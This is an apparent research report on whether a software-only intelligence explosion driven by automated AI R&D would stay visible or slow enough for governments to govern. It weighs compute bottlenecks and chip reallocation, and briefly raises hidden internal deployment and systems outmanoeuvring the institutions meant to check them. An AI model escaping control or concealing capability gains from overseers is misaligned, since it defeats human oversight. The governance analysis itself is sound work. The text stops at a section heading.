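# Reasons a software-only intelligence explosion may stay visible or slow enough to govern

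## What is a software-only intelligence explosion, and why might nobody outside notice it in time?

A software-only intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that years of AI progress happen in months or less, while the stock of chips stays the same. Nobody has observed one yet. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

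Good's argument doesn't specify what the machines would improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three possibilities: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, or AI and robots build more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while manufacturing a new chip design takes many months and building a new factory takes years. Forethought also expects AI companies to automate software work first, because it is entirely digital and happens in-house.

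"Software" covers nearly everything except the hardware: training algorithms, data, the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts around a finished model. Companies will keep buying chips, but the thought experiment holds the stock of chips fixed to find out whether better software alone would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

### How the loop runs

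Suppose a company has AI systems that can do the work of its research staff, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. This is called AI R&D automation, and the company uses it to improve its own software. Some improvements reduce the computation needed to run a model, so the same chips can run more copies. Others make the next model more capable, so each copy does better research. The larger and better workforce finds the next improvement sooner, and the company uses it almost at once.

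*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest current account of this mechanism. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper estimates the size of an automated research workforce from the number of tokens (fragments of words) AI models can generate. OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands the leading AI companies employ.

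The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need about as much computing to run as today's models, but it might need more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a system that needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such systems would do the work of a few thousand people, so the explosion would begin with a workforce about the size of the present one. More efficient software would then enlarge that workforce, so this possibility is more a reason to expect a delay than to rule out the loop.

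Part of the loop already exists. Anthropic reports that AI carried out 1% of the company's R&D work by itself in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues, who cite these figures, judge that the productivity gains still fall short of self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers.

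### One stock of chips, three uses

AI companies use compute, meaning computing hardware and its use, in three ways. Training compute builds the final model. Experimental compute tests ideas, usually on smaller models, before the company tries them in a full training run. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or for the company's own research. A company can move chips between these uses. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. But while chips are running AI researchers, they can't be used to test those researchers' ideas. Much of the dispute over a compute bottleneck is about this trade-off.

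Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double it about every four and a half months. At that rate, a model that needs 100 units of training compute today would need about 50 after four and a half months. A company could then use the same chips to train an equally capable model faster or to train a more capable one.

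Inference efficiency is separate from training efficiency and affects the loop more directly. If running a model takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Better training efficiency makes the researchers smarter rather than more numerous, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in ability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, but concede that this is questionable.

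### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Forethought illustrates a software-only intelligence explosion with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of running AI, after which the same chips can run two researchers, who together write two papers a month. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

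| Papers needed for the first three doublings | r | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | about 0.6 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | about 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research gets harder in all three rows. In the top row, it gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so progress fades. In the middle row, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. In the bottom row, the workforce grows faster than research gets harder, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Taken literally, the bottom row implies infinitely many doublings within eight months. That can't happen, because r has to fall below 1 as software nears its physical limits. Nobody knows how far off those limits are.

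The same result follows from the equation that Chan and colleagues borrow from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of software and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation the researchers are themselves software, so E grows in proportion to A. Substitute that in, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

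Progress can still be dramatic when r is below 1. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, Forethought calculates a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year before progress slows markedly. An r above 1 produces acceleration only if nothing else prevents it.

Chan and colleagues discuss many things that might slow or limit an explosion: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time. On diminishing returns, they read the rather thin historical data as favouring r above 1. They call the evidence on compute mixed. They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028, but models increasingly learn from their own attempts wherever success can be checked quickly. Such checks are far more common in AI research than in biology, so an explosion might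 go further in the narrow capabilities useful for improving AI algorithms than in the broad ones that matter across the economy.

The case is weakest on the remaining two frictions. For tasks that resist automation, the paper relies on a theoretical model in which AI improves hardware as well as software, so the model supports a software-only explosion indirectly at best. For slow processes, chiefly training runs that can last three months or more, the paper acknowledges that direct evidence is lacking. Companies could keep improving one model after its main training run instead of training a new one from scratch, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow. The paper establishes that a software-only explosion is consistent with the evidence so far. It doesn't forecast one, but the possibility is reason enough to ask who would notice.

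### Why outsiders might miss it

A company can profit from a model without selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, was an early and influential account of the worry that companies may keep their best systems to themselves. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and describes two incentives for doing this. First, AI researchers are a frontier company's scarcest labour, so a system that can replace them may be worth more used internally than sold. Second, rivals can use a system once it is on the market. Even when this worry was far from pressing, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

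In the primer's example, algorithmic efficiency normally improves threefold a year, and an internal AI system raises that to ninefold. A year's worth of progress then takes six months, and the company can immediately use the improved system to help develop its successor. Stix and colleagues warned that the resulting build-up of power might be "virtually impossible to detect from the outside" because all this could happen through software, without the large hardware purchases that outsiders had relied on as a signal.

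That complicates compute governance, the rules and monitoring schemes that act on AI through its chips, data centres and training runs. Many proposals start from chips because they are physical, expensive and countable. But if a rule covers every training run above a certain size, and one company's algorithmic efficiency rises eightfold, a model that used to require four times the threshold now requires half of it, so the rule no longer covers it. The regulator's count of chips would still be correct, but it would no longer be a good guide to what the company can do.

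A software-only intelligence explosion may also have no single moment to notice. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that automation in general is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event, and that most of it will happen out of public view.

The past year at Anthropic offers a mild test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff and published its findings on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The estimate is close to the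 doubled pace in the Apollo calculation, but METR used a different measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

Outsiders could have seen the acceleration only in part. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic had already put the speed-up at about 1.7 in the documentation for one of its models, and it invited METR in. So outsiders did learn of the acceleration, though more or less on the company's terms, and a doubled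 pace is still far short of an explosion.

The larger worry is that a government might find out too late to have much left to decide. In an illustration by Chan and colleagues, progress reaches ten times its present pace about a year and a half after full automation, and sooner under other assumptions. Defences often depend on slow physical work. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture and deliver the vaccine while the virus spread by itself. Chan and colleagues also fear that staff would lose control of systems they no longer build themselves, and that whoever controlled those systems could outmanoeuvre the institutions meant to check them.

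### Seen, slow and governed

Governing an explosion here requires someone outside the company to learn of the acceleration, believe it, and still be able to change its course. Convincing outsiders is difficult. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated R&D and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and poorly suited to the question. A company's word may be too weak to either reassure or alarm anyone, particularly when the company has a product or shares to sell.

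Whether an intelligence explosion would be visible and whether it would be slow are separate questions, though people who doubt the worry tend to run them together. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) expresses scepticism about speed. An outside inspector working inside the company might report the acceleration on its first day, but if the decisive part is over in ten weeks, no legislature will have time to pass a law. Or the acceleration might take three years while the company releases only models that keep to the old trend, giving the public no reason to act. Anthropic's year seems closer to the second case. Slowness helps visibility somewhat, since every extra month is another chance for information to get out, but visibility slows an explosion only if someone acts on what they see.

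Five arguments support the claim that a software-only intelligence explosion may stay visible or slow enough to govern. The first is that millions of AI researchers would soon run short of chips for their experiments, so either progress would stall or the company would have to buy hardware that others can count. The second is that training runs, experiments and increasingly hard problems would stretch the acceleration over many months or years. The third is that hundreds of employees would know about it and some would talk. The fourth is that competitors only a few months behind would soon reach the same point, making a hidden lead hard to keep. The fifth is that gains this large would show up in products, revenue and share prices, which investors have good reason to watch.

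## Would a fixed stock of chips bring the acceleration to a halt?

AI research depends on experiments, because nobody can work out on paper whether a new training method will beat the old one. Someone has to train a model with it, and training takes chips. A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Its researchers could speed up progress for a while by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early, but after that the number of chips would limit the pace. Because ideas get harder to find, each advance would take more experiments than the last, so progress would slow down.

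Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the compute bottleneck as one of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion, and restates it in the form economists use, which quantifies the limit.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The formula describes production from two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short. For AI research it reads

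research input = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is cognitive labour, whether human or AI. K is the compute available for experiments, and a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. ρ determines how well one input can substitute for the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, a company short of chips can compensate by adding researchers. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer input limits output.

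If we measure labour and compute in units of today's amounts, L, K and research input all equal 1. If K stays at 1 while L grows, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and so does the labour term. Research input therefore rises towards a ceiling of (1−a)^(1/ρ).

If a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. With ten times the labour, L^ρ is about 0.63, and its average with 1 is about 0.815. Raising that to the power −5 gives 2.8, so ten times as many researchers produce about 2.8 times the research input. The table shows the same calculation for other values of ρ, with a fixed at 0.5.

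| ρ | σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Forethought treats research input as the speed of software progress. On that assumption, if ρ is −0.2, giving a company an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers today would speed up its software progress at most about thirtyfold. If ρ is −1, it would only double the speed. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's.

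In a blog post that Forethought quotes, the research institute Epoch AI argued that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Epoch based this on an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Forethought wasn't sure where the tenfold figure came from, but the growth equation in the previous section gives one way to reach a figure like it. At the ceiling, research effort stops rising with software quality A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β) and falls with every improvement. If the ceiling is M, the pace returns to today's by the time software has improved by a factor of M^r, at the latest. With r at 1.2, a ceiling of 5.7 allows an eightfold improvement and a ceiling of 32 allows a 64-fold one. At the doubling time of four and a half months that Chan and colleagues use, those gains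 equal roughly 14 and 27 months of ordinary software progress.

Forethought sets a, the weight on experiments, at one half for convenience. If a company spends its money well, the weight on an input should match that input's share of the research budget. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two thirds goes to experiments, a is two thirds, and with ρ still at −0.2 the ceiling falls from 32 to less than 8. If a company could instead reorganise its research so that experiments carried a weight of only a tenth, the ceiling would rise to 100,000. Changes in a and ρ, both poorly known, can therefore make the bottleneck severe or negligible.

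### Opposite answers from the same four companies

An elasticity estimated for factories may not hold for AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate it for AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Some of these companies are young, so the dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

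Their method is to watch how companies respond to prices. For a company that keeps its costs down,

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is a researcher's wage and p the price of a unit of compute. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by raising compute per researcher more than in proportion, σ is above 1 and the two inputs are substitutes. If they raised it less than in proportion, the inputs are complements.

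Whitfill and Wu got a σ of 2.58 using raw compute as the input. This makes an explosion more plausible, since extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run at the size of its biggest models, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, because useful experiments may have to get larger as the best models do. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

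An invented example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, while research compute per researcher and the compute in a frontier training run both grow a hundredfold. In raw compute, a tenfold change in relative price went with a hundredfold change in compute per researcher, so σ is 2. But a frontier-sized experiment now needs a hundred times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to a researcher. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

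Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. In favour of the frontier version, they point out that adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. The argument for the raw-compute version is that its data are better.

A serious weakness of the frontier version is that it in effect assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Only changes over time affect the estimate, so a wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but if it drifted, the result could be badly wrong. The ratio is uncertain even for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues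 cite an estimate that 90% of the company's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training.

The raw-compute estimate is also uncertain. It stayed well above 1 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from DeepMind, for which they had the best wage figures, and when they left out 2024. But it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, and that is too close to 1 to show whether compute and research labor are substitutes or complements.

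Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, an explosion needs only an r above 1, as in the previous section. If σ is below 1, an explosion needs new ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI. They consider this fairly implausible.

The case in between, where σ is exactly 1, gets less attention. There is no ceiling, but limited compute still slows progress, and an explosion requires a × r > 1. With labour's weight at one third, r has to be above 3. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published estimates of r. The central figures are all below 2, and only three of the ranges extend above 3. So an explosion isn't guaranteed even without a hard ceiling. It also matters whether better software reduces the compute that experiments need.

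### Would smaller experiments do?

Forethought thinks a fixed stock of chips would not halt the acceleration. Research needs experiments, but when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research labor and the number of experiments then both grow during an explosion, even if nobody buys a chip. This undercuts the argument for a ceiling, which assumes that a fixed stock of chips limits researchers to a fixed number of experiments.

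A sceptic can answer with Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training run. If that is right, better algorithms don't let a company run more of these experiments, because researchers who get more out of each chip will also train a better frontier model with the same chips, and an experiment worth doing will still take the same fraction of the company's chips.

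Forethought replies that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that supply could support kept falling. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly need frontier-sized experiments. It's weaker evidence that a fixed stock of chips would be enough, because the total compute available for smaller experiments grew enormously during the same decade.

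Researchers already run small experiments and extrapolate. If a training run at a thousandth of frontier size reliably predicts the results of a full-size run, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute it would otherwise use for one. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model and find that it doesn't change whether an explosion happens, because the number of experiments rises a thousandfold once and then stays fixed. To keep avoiding the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, first from a thousandth of the size and then from a millionth.

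### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

That kind of extrapolation works only if the same improvements help both small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that this wasn't true of the biggest past improvements.

An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, undid well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested raised efficiency less than tenfold. Including published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total gain was still less than a hundredfold.

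Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The group trained models at a range of sizes using both the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, which transformers replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the training compute of a typical notable model of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A second change, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain the group could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

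A company with a fixed stock of chips may therefore lack the compute to get the full benefit of its best ideas, and it may fail to recognise those ideas. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher who tested such an algorithm only on a small model would discard it.

The figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), tiny by the standards of 2023. The experiments also don't cover improvements in training data, or the reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning (training on a model's own successes and failures) of the past two years.

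Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show how much could depend on this. Let C be the capability of an AI system, A the quality of its algorithms and T its training compute. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

so that doubling the quality of the algorithms is always as good as doubling the compute. As an extreme alternative, they propose

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Fix T at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, just as it would under the usual assumption. Raising A further, to 1,000, does nothing. Capability stays at T², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. If the company then doubled its training compute to 200, capability would jump to 40,000, because the better algorithms would at last have something to work with. Under this model, a million AI researchers could make one brilliant discovery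 after another without producing a more capable system.

The toy model limits progress on fixed chips more than the evidence behind it supports. By the group's extrapolation, a company still using LSTMs, with enough chips to train a typical notable model of 2023, could have switched to transformers and gained the equivalent of 352 times more compute without buying more chips. Scale-dependent algorithms therefore help a company with a fixed stock of chips, as long as the stock is already large. They stop helping only if every remaining discovery needs more compute than the company has, and the historical record doesn't establish that.

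Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the pattern. Companies have been adding compute every year, so they looked for and found algorithms that make good use of ever more compute. They had little reason to search for algorithms that do more with a fixed amount. A company that couldn't get more chips would have its AI researchers work on that problem, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. The historical evidence can't settle whether this explanation is right, because nearly all the scale-dependent gain comes from two innovations, and both arrived while compute was growing fast.

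Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also leaves the question open. It describes the bottleneck argument as suggestive but the evidence as shaky, and says automated researchers might plausibly get round the bottleneck. It adds that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. The net effect of the two corrections is unclear.

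### Why the ceiling might be high

Much of Forethought's case is that economy-wide estimates of ρ are weak evidence about AI research. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many factors of ten, and nobody has tested the CES formula anywhere near that range. The table above is reliable only if the formula's shape is right, and economists chose that shape largely because it is easy to work with.

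The estimates also tend to cover short periods. A factory that hires twice as many workers can't do much with them next year, but over decades its owners can redesign production to suit the larger workforce. Long-run estimates of ρ are therefore closer to zero. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks, in which case the long-run estimates would apply almost immediately. This seems right for planning and coding, but less obviously so for anything the researchers can learn only by waiting for an experiment to finish.

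The estimates also leave out the effect of smarter workers, which an explosion would bring along with more of them. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times faster. If that is even roughly right, the ceiling of 5.7 implied by American manufacturing must be too low, because better human researchers using the same chips would reach it without any AI. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and researchers may well overrate how much talent contributes.

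More generally, Forethought considers a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather doubtful, because abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failures early, tune every layer of the software, and come up with better ideas to test. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. These estimates are judgements, formed partly in conversation with AI researchers, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could defend a low maximum speed.

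A company might also make progress through better scaffolding around a finished model or better training data, which may need fewer large experiments. The CES formula treats compute as something every path needs, but the company would take whichever path used the fewest chips, so a fixed stock of chips would have to block every path to halt progress. This is the argument for giving compute a low weight in the formula, and the earlier arithmetic showed that a low weight can raise the ceiling enormously.

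Having AI workers do a neural network's calculations by reasoning would not save compute, because the workers run on chips too, and simulating the network this way would use far more chips than running it. Forethought notes that with infinitely many AI workers, you could do this and need no experimental compute at all, but it offers the example only as a point of principle.

Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks, meaning that software alone delivers the equivalent of at least 100,000 times more training compute in less than a year.

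### What 2026 has added

The newest work on the fixed stock is a model by Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI. He divides AI research into a large number of tasks, all of them needed, and counts as compute only the chips that run AI researchers. He finds that for progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over a growing share of the tasks and do each one with less and less compute.

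Efficiency gains and growth in the share of tasks AI can do can't make up for each other. If AI gets more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the humans doing the remaining tasks limit the pace. If AI can do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the company just spreads the same chips over more work. Tadepalli measures each kind of improvement with a returns figure like r, and both figures have to be above 1 for the acceleration to continue. His central estimate is 3.45 for the growing share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency barely meets the requirement.

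Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so a fixed stock of chips may limit an explosion by limiting how many AI researchers it can run. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and final training runs, and a shortage there could only make an explosion less likely.

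In the model, the ceiling on research output also rises as AI takes over the tasks that limit it, so a ceiling calculated once may not hold. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, which looks low enough in the table above to stop the acceleration. While humans still do half of the tasks, research output can't exceed about six times what humans would produce alone. When they do a tenth, the limit is more than 360 times. The limit from experiments is harder to raise, because an AI researcher can replace a human one but can't replace the computation an experiment requires, and can only find ways to use less of it.

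METR set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more. This suggests that current AI agents can run out of good ideas before they run out of compute, and that adding more of them wouldn't help much. However, this is only one task, and the agents' curve comes from a single run. Better systems might level off much later.

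OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI apparently thinks more AI labour is still worth having, since a company that believed experiments were its only bottleneck wouldn't give those chips to AI programmers. However, the starting share may have been tiny, and Cunningham and colleagues could find no public figures on what any company spends this way.

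More modelling of this kind is unlikely to settle the dispute. Companies hired more people, bought more chips and built bigger models at the same time, so estimates from historical data depend on how an economist separates the effects of each. Experiments could separate these effects. The data also come from a period when research inputs grew a few-fold each year, whereas an explosion would multiply AI labour by thousands.

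The most direct experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and compare how much each achieved. Varying the number of researchers as well would give a proper estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues propose this, and suggest using AI researchers instead of human ones because the experiment would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

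Other experiments would test whether small-scale results can be trusted by trying improvements found in small models at a series of larger sizes. If most carry over, a company can rely on small experiments, and the ceiling on progress with a fixed stock of chips is high. Retraining old models on new data, and new models on old data, would help show how much "algorithmic" progress really comes from better data. If most of it does, an explosion would depend more on how quickly AI can produce good data and less on algorithms. The problem with all these tests is that checking whether an idea works at frontier size takes a frontier-sized stock of chips, so only a handful of companies can do it, and they have little reason to publish the results.

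### A limit that may arrive late

On the evidence so far, a fixed stock of chips would probably slow an explosion eventually. But even if ρ is −0.2, the pessimistic end of Forethought's range, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would make research about ten times faster, compared with about 32 times faster if there were no ceiling. That difference greatly affects how far the explosion ultimately goes, but a government trying to respond in the early months would find either pace hard to keep up with.

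In the rough calculation from earlier, with a ceiling of 32 and r at 1.2, software could become up to 64 times more efficient before its progress fell back to today's pace. That is far short of the 100,000-fold gain in Forethought's definition. Reaching that gain under the same formula would require ρ to be closer to zero than about −0.07, or better software to reduce the compute that experiments need. But a 64-fold gain is still more than two years of ordinary software progress, and it would add to whatever AI systems could already do when they took over the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a different method and gets a larger figure, more than three years of total AI progress from software alone, at about the time AI systems overtake the best human scientists and engineers. How many months such a gain would take depends on training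 runs and other delays as well as on chips.

A company that reached the ceiling would have more AI researchers than it could use, so it would move chips from running them to running experiments. That could help only until the researchers had no more chips to spare. Beyond that point, research input is proportional to compute under the formula, so doubling the chips would double the research input, and more labour would add nothing. The company would then have a stronger reason to buy chips than ever before.

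## Would a company short of compute have to buy chips where others can see it?

A shortage of compute would expose an intelligence explosion only if five things were true: compute limits the company's research, the company can't free enough chips from its other work, it therefore buys or rents more, someone outside notices, and that person concludes that AI research is accelerating, even though the obvious explanation is that business is good. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three.

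Compute plausibly limits research, at least late in an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, describes compute as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. But a company short of compute has a cheaper option than buying chips.

### Chips the company already has

A company that sells AI could get more compute for research without buying chips, by reassigning the chips that serve its customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between research and development, which includes training, and running products for around a billion users. Moving all the chips that serve customers to research would therefore roughly double OpenAI's research compute. But OpenAI would lose its income, and its users would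 notice that its products had stopped working.

A less drastic way to free chips for research is to serve the same customers with fewer of them. If a company splits its chips evenly between customers and research, and better software halves the compute each answer takes, customers need only a quarter of the chips and research compute rises by half. OpenAI already uses its models to find such savings, and credits GPT-5.6 Sol with achieving several of them autonomously. But it also reports that demand is growing faster than capacity, and a company in that position would have to turn away new business if it gave the freed chips to research.

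A growing company can also give all its new chips to research without taking any away from serving customers. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The table shows how each choice would affect a company that starts with half its chips on research.

| What the company does | Research compute compared with before |
|---|---|
| Halves the compute customers use | 1.5 times |
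| Stops serving customers | 2 times |
| Quadruples its chips and keeps the even split | 4 times |
| Quadruples its chips and gives all the new ones to research | 7 times |

In the last row, the company buys as many chips as in the row above, so an observer who counted only purchases couldn't tell the two cases apart. The reserve also grows with commercial success. A company that used 80% of its chips for customers could in principle switch them to research and multiply its research compute by five.

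Other companies' reserves are harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The rest includes staff and other costs as well as compute for customers, so it doesn't show how many chips Anthropic could move.

A company would gain less by skipping final training runs to free up compute for its other research. If final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, as estimated earlier, skipping them would have increased the compute for its other research and development by about 11%. Epoch AI found that final runs also took a minority of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed the figures as they prepared to go public.

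A company can quickly move chips from one project to another. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the next week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall and implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. Taking chips from paying customers would be harder, because the company has promised them a service, but moving the chips doesn't seem technically difficult.

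OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a July announcement, reported that the share of the company's research compute that runs its AI coding systems grew 100-fold in six months. This is the most dramatic published case of reallocation, but also the hardest to interpret. The announcement doesn't give the starting or final share, though the share must have started at 1% or less because it can't exceed 100%. Token use by internal agents grew only about 22-fold over the same period, perhaps because newer models need more compute per token or because the two figures cover different teams. OpenAI cautions that such measures of adoption don't by themselves measure research progress.

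Even so, OpenAI's use of its chips changed enormously in half a year. Outsiders know this because the company chose to publish the figure, and they could not have learned it by counting chips or buildings.

A company can also pay for heavy use of AI in research out of its ordinary compute budget. By mid-August, a researcher at the 90th percentile of use at OpenAI used more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. If a thousand researchers did that every day for a year, it would cost about $2.6 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026.

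### How better AI pays for more chips

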